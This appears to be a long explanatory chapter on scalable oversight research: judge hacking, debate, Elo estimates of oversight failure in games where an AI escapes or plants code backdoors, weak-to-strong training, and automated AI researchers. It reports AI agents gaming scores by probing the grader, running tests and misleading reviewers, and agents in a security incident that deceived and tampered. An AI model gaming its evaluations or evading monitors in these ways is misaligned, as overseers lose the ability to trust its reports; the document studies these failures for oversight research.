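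The three judges that improved mostly worked through the answer themselves, with or without a critic. One of the others, a small OpenAI model, did so without a critic in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31%, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The critic was no better than this judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge gained nothing by relying on it instead of checking the answer itself. A later account that adds mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

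Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the worse error in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing. A person who can't test the critic's objection can only repeat it, as the OpenAI model did.

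### The judge's ability or the gap

As AI improves, a human judge's ability stays about the same while the gap between her and the model widens, so it matters whether judge hacking depends on her ability or on the gap. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on school mathematics against eight AI judges, in 12 pairings. The table gives the results for the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) with three judges from one family and with an answer key.

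| Source of the reward | Judge rates a right answer above a wrong one (at the start) | Answers accepted, before and after | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 67.7% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 80.8% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 87.3% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | – | 61% → 65% |

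Every judge in the table accepted more answers after training, although the model had not become more accurate. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers after training (rank correlation −0.69).

If a judge's size advantage over the model determined how soon it failed, a judge with a larger advantage should fail later. Wang compared a judge about six times the size of its model with a more able judge about five times the size of its model. The first judge failed 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that a judge's own ability mattered more than its size advantage. But Wang says that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and it solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about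 judges that are much less able than the models they score.

The two explanations also overlap, since a better model can make a judge less accurate even when the judge's knowledge hasn't changed. Wang paired four of the judges with both models, and all four were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger model.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to estimate the effect of the gap. Chess players use these ratings to predict results, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. From the results, they fitted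 curves relating skill in each game to general rating.

From these curves they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI had a general rating 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
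| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead means little, because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the debate judge does barely better than chance. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

The estimates also already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, a method Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 73% overall. The table shows the estimates for the best number of steps in each game.

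In debates on a set of general-knowledge questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to detect.

The models in these games deceived because they were instructed to, and none had been trained with rewards for beating the overseer. Such training could make them harder to oversee than their general ratings suggest. Engels and colleagues also did not rate any human overseers, so their curves cannot be used to estimate how reliable the first step would be in a chain that begins with a person.

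## Strong models trained on weak labels

In the first step of such a chain, a person supervises a model that may be better at the task than she is, so some of her labels will be wrong. These mistakes may do little harm if the model can already answer correctly and only has to learn which question she is asking. Suppose someone who knows little about mushrooms sorts 1,000 photographs into edible and poisonous and gets a fifth of them wrong. An expert on fungi can look at the two piles, work out that they are meant to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and then sort new photographs far better than the first person could.

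Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only needs to draw out what the model already knows. They hoped that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels would become more accurate than that supervisor, and they called this result weak-to-strong generalization.

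### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers, then had it label new questions. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
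3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. One that drops to 56% has a PGR of −0.2.

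The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. The table shows the 2023 results.

| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-option language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
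| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more across small gaps | Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the replies without the ratings |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. Ordinary training penalises a student whenever it disagrees with a label. Burns and colleagues added a term that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested several ways to improve weak-to-strong training, and only a version of this term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

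The chatbot task gave the worst results and is the closest to what human evaluators do in RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it. They measured only how well the student predicted people's preferences. They did not then use the student as a reward model to train another model, which could have learned to exploit the student's errors.

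### Why a student can beat its teacher

Training rewards the student for repeating its supervisor's labels, but the student can still become more accurate than the supervisor, partly because some mistakes are hard to copy. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 similar questions and gets 600 right, and nothing in the questions predicts which 400 she gets wrong. The student's best way to predict her labels is to give the right answer every time. But if she mislabels exactly the questions that contain a double negative, a student that notices this can match all 1,000 labels, and will then be wrong as often as she is.

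The students in the 2023 experiments copied some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a simple kind of student mathematically. They split a supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it can't, which it filters out. Suppose the student can represent the truth perfectly. Supervisor A has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, and supervisor B has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. B is more accurate, but a student trained by B ends up with a squared error of 4, while one trained by A ends up with 1. In one of Li and Cai's own examples, the supervisors' average squared error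 is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

An organisation choosing among several weak supervisors can't just pick the most accurate one. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data, however plentiful, may not be enough to identify the best supervisor for a given student. A few correct labels can be enough, but someone has to be able to provide them.

The other part of the answer is what the student learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with hundreds of versions of two families of open models, saved at successive points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining did not outperform their supervisors, but later ones did, and the change was fairly sharp.

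In the hard problems their theory covers, a student that starts from random settings learns nothing useful even from correct labels. Pretraining puts the student close enough to the right solution for training on noisy labels to move it closer. The improvement levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias, so pretraining does not remove the effect of consistent mistakes.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a student model whose pretraining has narrowed the search for the feature a task needs to a small region, but has not found the exact feature. They prove that weak labels can be enough to find it. The number of examples required depends on the size of that region, not on the much larger space of all possible inputs. Under certain conditions, the student also keeps its other skills. The proofs cover small two-layer networks,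 and the experiments used synthetic data.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages besides pretraining that theorists have given the student to explain how it can outperform the teacher: more capacity, stronger penalties against fitting every detail of the labels, and an early end to training. Yao and colleagues accept that such mechanisms can work without pretraining, but think pretraining matters most in language models.

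### When the student ends up worse

Stopping early helps because a student tends to learn the general pattern before the individual mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows this in a simplified image model with plenty of data. The student first corrects wrong labels, but too much further training can make it less accurate. Burns and colleagues also found that when the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language questions by about 0.15, but they could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

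Supervisors also do worse on material they aren't used to. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs distorted in 19 ways, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the stronger model was less accurate than the classifier.

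One remedy uses several weak supervisors. The student first learns from the examples on which they all agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it never saw the correct answers. But if all the supervisors share a mistake, the student will learn that mistake first.

Another remedy is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's internal activity. They then trained students only on the highest-scoring answers. The table gives the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student on five sets of general-knowledge questions. Its teacher was right 52.6% of the time. The PGR values are calculated from the accuracies.

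| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| Weak labels the network trusted | 87.1% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 1.00 |

Training on the trusted labels worked as well as training on correct ones. But PGR can overstate the effect of weak supervision. The student in the top row was far ahead of its teacher before it saw any labels, so most of its PGR did not come from weak supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the student's own starting point. By that measure, training on the randomly chosen labels achieved 87% of the possible improvement.

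The network that predicts trust needs correct labels from a related source, such as easier mathematics problems. It becomes less reliable when the form of the task changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also uses a model's internal activity as input, so a version for human supervisors would have to rely on other signs that a label is wrong.

### A small model's mistakes and a person's

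In all these experiments, the weak supervisor is a model. The biggest doubt about them is whether a strong model would respond to a person's mistakes the same way as it does to a model's.

Suppose the person sorting mushrooms calls every red one poisonous. The expert might notice and conclude that the piles show which mushrooms the sorter fears. If the sorter is right about 80% of the photographs, a student that learns which mushrooms are poisonous will match 80% of her labels. Training favours a student that learns to predict her opinion, because it could match all of them.

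Language models are well placed to learn the mistakes of human labelers, because they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and can predict what people will think and say. They have no such training in predicting the mistakes of small models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. They found that larger students copy fewer mistakes, but with human labels larger students might even copy more. Some human mistakes are regular enough to learn, such as favoring long or flattering answers.

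In early tests with artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found that student models gained less when the mistakes were easier to copy, though the confidence reward could still help. They suggest testing the comparison directly by having eight- or nine-year-old children label questions for the strongest models.

Human labels could also work better than a model's, because people who know less than a strong model may still make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the similarity between supervisor and student predicts how much the student will gain. Li and Cai take this as evidence that a good supervisor complements the student. The same paper finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

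Another difference is that the student's pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, along with people's answers. Knowledge that no human has can't be in that text, and may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that it can be drawn out. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet, even though its pretraining had not included the category names.

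### Nine Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had handed the search for better methods to AI. To measure what people could do, two of them first spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

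They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next. After five more days they had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could invent methods, whereas the researchers had only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so part of their final score may reflect choices that happened to suit the test questions.

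Several of the methods are easy to follow. A sound preference between two replies shouldn't depend on which comes first, so one method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for being confident and giving the same verdict in either order. This requires no labels. Another, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues call "alien", has a PGR of 0.75 and keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the strong model already groups them.

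The results only partly carried over to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. The team also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but its 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

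### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem.

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer.
- In coding, agents ran the programs on tests to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.
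- Agents also worked out which programs had come from the same AI model, and which models' programs were more often correct.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set and watched whether the score went up. This revealed the correct answer to that question.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies that differed only in their random starting values, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation.

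None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

People who could not have matched the agents' results were still able to oversee them, because checking a method was much easier than inventing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. For example, a researcher who sees that an agent ran a program to find out whether it works knows that the score doesn't measure what the student learned.

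But they had two advantages a newcomer would lack. They had worked on the problem themselves, so they knew what a legitimate solution looks like, and they had the correct answers. PGR requires a ceiling model trained on correct labels, so nobody can compute it for questions that no person can answer, which are the questions these methods are ultimately meant for. In the trial on Sonnet 4, the team could still measure the result, so they found out that the method no longer worked.

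Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify. They suggest training the agents to make their work understandable. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results, and that the main bottleneck in alignment research may shift from having ideas to designing reliable tests.

### Overseeing 1,601 methods

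A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave people more tools for inspection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Public tests exist for all ten, so the agents again had scores to improve.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents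 chose their own direction.

The people contributed mainly by deciding what to measure and how to catch cheating. They kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper once the results came in. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A person could therefore read what an agent had intended without having to work it out from the code.

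After the runs, an AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Other agents had built training data that imitated the tests or had tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem. The true number could be higher, since the reviewer that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8 and might miss what the agents missed. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

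In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the AI researcher and wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on these examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker system can thus improve a stronger one without judging each of its answers correctly, but it needs a test that measures the outcome. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise.

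### Labels that only rule an answer out

Measuring how well any of these methods works still requires correct answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proposes a way to measure an AI's accuracy when no single person can supply those answers. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to say what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

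Suppose an AI has to choose among K possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each patient, the organisers pick one diagnosis at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If she says yes, they have the answer. If she says no, they have ruled out one wrong diagnosis, and because they picked at random, each wrong diagnosis was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

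Whenever the AI is wrong, it has therefore chosen the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1). If its accuracy is A, it chooses the ruled-out option at a rate of (1 − A)/(K − 1). Turning this around gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × rate.

With four options and a rate of 0.1, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 0.7. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know the right diagnosis for any of the patients included in it.

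Each of these labels carries less information than a full answer, so the organisers need more of them. To match the precision of n full answers, they need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the accuracy. Matching 100 full answers therefore takes 386 ruled-out options with four options and an accuracy of 0.7, and 7,100 with 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2.

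Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing question sets. On medical exam questions, a small OpenAI model scored 92.7% against the full answer key, and estimates from 300 ruled-out options also averaged 92.7%. On a harder set, the average of three estimates was within one percentage point of the full-key score, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The researchers also used ruled-out options to choose among AI agent designs, and the chosen designs outperformed ones written by hand. They generated all the labels from the known answers, so no specialists took part.

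The method requires less of each person than a diagnosis would, but it still relies on their having an advantage in knowledge in one narrow field. The cardiologist must be able to recognise heart disease. The question also needs a fixed list of options, and the method measures only the AI's overall accuracy, so a doctor can't use the result to decide whether to accept the AI's answer for a particular patient.

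Mistakes by the specialists matter more as the AI improves. Suppose the organisers ask them about one of four possible diagnoses for each of 400 patients. In about 100 cases, that diagnosis will happen to be correct. If the specialists wrongly reject 10 of those and make no other mistakes, they will rule out 310 diagnoses, including 10 correct ones. A flawless AI will have chosen those 10, so its accuracy under the formula will be only 90%.

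## Fact-checkers and investigators who work through AI assistants

The specialists in that method judge only what they already know about, and they never see the AI's reasoning. Many evaluators need more help. In rater assistance, a human evaluator uses an AI tool that finds evidence, criticises the output under review or explains it. In hybridization, the AI decides the items on which it is confident, and people decide the rest.

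Both methods aim at complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. With hybridization, the gain over using the AI for everything is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on those items).

People who are worse than the AI overall can still help if they are better than it on the items they receive. An overseer who has never outperformed the AI overall needs such items to exist and a way to find them without already knowing the answers.

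### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users. People recruited online, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

An AI rater did the same job by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. People decided the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, where 62% or fewer of the runs agreed.

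| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People with the AI's evidence, majority vote | – | 84.5% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | – |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on the 280 | 91.3% | – |

Unassisted people were almost 11 points better than the AI on 15% of the sentences, which accounts for the 1.6-point gain. But of the roughly 236 sentences the AI got wrong, it was confident about some 125, so no person looked at those.

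The researchers then compared nine kinds of assistance, with about 70 people in each group. On the 280 sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time individually. The only kind of help that made a significant difference was showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. People who received this help were right 73.3% of the time.

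On sentences where the AI's verdict was correct, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score did similar harm, although the scores were fairly accurate and the interface warned that the AI could be mistaken. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, much like a one-turn debate, neither helped nor hurt.

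A rater can check a quotation by reading the text around it, as Bowman's participants did with their stories, but she may have to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. The AI can still leave out the quotation that matters.

Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because the assisted ratings date from a later round that was open to earlier participants. In a third round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the AI's evidence no longer helped them. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence together now made them less accurate overall. Hybridization with unassisted people still worked, reaching 90.3%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the kind of help raters get has to change with their skill.

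Other, more careful human raters produced the answer key in this study. The AI outperformed a typical rater in a hurry, but people with enough time could still tell whether a sentence was true.

### A gain of 0.4 points

A larger mix of tasks produced much weaker results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, including Jain, collected 1,886 items from nine sources for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Some items tested factual or expert knowledge, others tested reading of long texts, and about 300 required judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. For the human answers, the team recruited 420 people with experience of evaluating AI from an online pool, but did not select them for expertise in the subjects.

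The researchers dropped one set of questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. On the remaining 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining the AI's answers with people's scored 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four items, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from no gain.

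The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items, so always trusting whichever was right could have raised accuracy by at most about nine percentage points over the AI alone. The combined system gained less than a twentieth of that. It sent very few items to people, because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items people would get right.

Confidence scores were useless on the suspicious transcripts. One test of a confidence score is to repeatedly pair a random right answer with a random wrong one and count how often the right one scores higher. Chance alone gives 50%. The best measure reached about 81% on a set of 191 low-confidence items from all the tasks, but every measure the researchers tried scored about 50% on the transcripts. Recalibration cannot fix this, because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

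People also had the most to add on these transcripts. In one of the three collections, people caught assistants that used social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as study material, and their errors hardly overlapped. An organisation could send the two kinds of threat to different checkers, but it would have to identify the kind of threat before knowing whether there was one.

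The labels in SHADE-Arena, another of the collections, should be treated with some caution. The AI agent had a hidden harmful task alongside its official one, and the researchers counted a transcript as innocent if the agent had not completed the hidden task. A person who noticed a failed attempt could therefore have been marked wrong. People scored 42.2% on this collection and the AI scored 57.8%, both below the score of about 67% they would have got by calling every transcript suspicious.

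### Two suggestions from the AI

Xu and colleagues also tried assisting raters on the items where the AI was least confident. In one version, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test items, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

| Items | People alone | People who saw two AI answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
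| 46 that the AI had right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| 76 that the AI had wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (not significant) |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the AI had right, although these made up little more than a third of all items. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of only 16 percentage points. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

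The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. A reader who had missed a detail in a long story could find it once she knew what to look for. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, people accepted wrong suggestions instead of doing the careful reasoning that might have led them to the answer.

In another version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to people. Accuracy on story questions rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, although there were few of them. The method did not improve results on the suspicious transcripts. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. It was also confident about nearly all of its subtasks, so people had little to do. An overseer who relies on an AI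 to divide the work also relies on it to produce subtasks that address her original question.

Even when they worked "alone", the people in this study were allowed to look things up with AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI exclusively. This may have made their errors more like the model's than those of people who had used no AI, and so reduced what they could add. Experts might also have contributed more, particularly on the hardest science questions.

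### What other experiments found

The results of Xu and colleagues fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

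Combining people with AI brought gains where people outperformed the AI and losses where the AI outperformed them. People who have never outperformed the AI are by definition in the second group, where combinations tend to bring losses.

The review compares a human-AI team with whichever of the two does better alone, so a team can lose that comparison and still help the person. Jain and colleagues give the example of CriticGPT, an AI critic that did better than individual people, though human-AI teams using it were no more accurate than CriticGPT alone. Such a tool helps someone who must sign off on the work, but an organisation that only wants the most accurate verdict would do better to use the AI alone.

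The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made systematically different errors. By contrast, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports disappointing results from experiments in which Alex Moehring gave AI to radiologists and fact-checkers. Pooling separate diagnoses may work better than showing someone the AI's answer first, but it requires people who can make a diagnosis on their own.

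Jain and colleagues give reasons to keep people involved even if they add little to average accuracy. An AI that is better overall can still fail badly on particular problems, and a person may resist tricks that fool a model. A capable AI rater might also deliberately sabotage the ratings. Finally, they say that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want, though this argument applies only to goals and preferences, not to errors of fact.

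### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Raters in laboratory studies receive one item at a time, but in the summer of 2026, three investigators had to work through AI assistants because there were too many records for people to read. OpenAI had invited them to examine a July security incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked and what went wrong.

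They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The records included about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, and a separate archive of more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts' length to 10,000 novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need about nine years to read that much.

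The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. METR estimated that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits for free and raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 400 million.

A typical search went as follows.

1. The investigators described a type of behaviour they wanted to find.
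2. The model went through every section of every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, followed some of them back into the transcripts, and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read the report and looked up some of the passages themselves.

They ran twelve such searches over the full set, which was too large for them to read themselves. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the searches the investigators still did not have time to read and use much of it.

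### How the AI readers erred

Some errors were plain mistakes. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search turned up useful examples, but many of the resulting claims did not hold up when checked.

The readers also missed things when the questions they were given were not precise enough. An early search for deception overlooked one form of tampering, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work. A search designed for that form of tampering then led to at least 96 cases. In another analysis, the model could not reliably tell two categories of activity apart, so the investigators merged them rather than publish figures that looked more precise than they were.

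Biased summaries were harder to catch. METR found that the AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One reader described an action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the action sound too serious, partly because other agents under investigation had approved of the action.

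GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved in the incident. METR saw no specific sign that the AI readers had lied, but says it could not rule out that they had done so without its noticing. Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, adds that the readers were about as capable as the agents they studied. His main conclusion was that there is no good way yet to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing and why.

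These investigators knew the subject well. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, so the investigators lagged in speed rather than judgment. Someone without that judgment would have seen the same polished reports and been less likely to notice that a summary was too favorable.

### How the staff checked them

The investigators' most consequential check was of how much relevant data they were missing. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 100 random messages from the archive and had an AI agent look for the transcript each one came from. The agent could trace only three of the 15 messages that related to the attack. METR warned that it was probably seeing a minority of the relevant activity.

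OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and then supplied a much more complete set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a likely source, leaving one unexplained.

Without the sample, the investigators could have written a confident account based on less than a third of the evidence. But an AI agent also did the tracing, and when OpenAI searched more carefully for the original fifteen messages, it found six in the first set, twice as many as METR's agent had. A person can confirm a reported match by reading the message in the transcript, but can't tell from a report of no match whether the message is missing or the search was poor.

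The transcripts did not show when individual actions took place, so AI agents helped write a program to work this out from clues such as clock readings. The investigators checked the results against the true times of 20 actions, which OpenAI looked up. The ten times that the program took directly from clues were correct to within seconds, and the ten it estimated were correct to within a few minutes.

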